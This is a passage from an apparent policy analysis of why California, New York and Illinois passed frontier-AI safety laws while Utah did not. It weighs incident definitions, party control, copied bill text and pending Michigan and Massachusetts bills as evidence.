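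Some weaknesses in the frontier laws have causes other than the lack of a prior incident. The 1962 drug law could require "adequate and well-controlled clinical studies" because medical researchers already knew how to run them. AI developers have no equally reliable test of whether a model is safe, and they would not immediately have one after a disaster.

A law written in advance also does not have to define incidents as narrowly as California did. The EU's code of practice came before any catastrophe too, but it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, separate from its deadlines for death and injury. Bargaining with the bill's opponents explains California's definition better than a failure to foresee the break-in does.

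### What five bills can prove

Five bills are too few to distinguish between five explanations that often predict the same outcome. The three successes are not fully independent either, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. If California had chosen a different definition of catastrophic risk, the other two states might well have copied that one.

Party control is another difficulty, because Democrats governed all three states that enacted a frontier law. Utah is the only Republican state among the five cases, and its bill could have failed for several reasons besides party.

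The five cases also leave out states where nobody introduced a frontier bill. Legislators in every state had heard of ChatGPT and could read the warnings of 2023, so those events cannot explain why California, New York and Illinois acted first. They may have acted first because they had AI companies, organized advocates or an interested legislator. Testing that would require comparing them with states that had similar conditions but did not act.

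Even a few cases can rule out some explanations. The Hugging Face break-in cannot have caused laws that governors signed before it happened. Illinois' audit requirement shows that lawmakers can pass requirements that go beyond existing company practice, and the fight over SB 1047 shows that covering few companies doesn't guarantee little resistance.

The pending bills could provide more evidence. Michigan's H.B. 4668 requires outside audits and covers some models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, while Massachusetts' S. 2630 is closer to SB 53. If the Massachusetts bill passed and Michigan's did not, that would support the explanation based on company practice. But legislators in both states now know about the break-in, so neither bill can show whether they would have acted without an incident.
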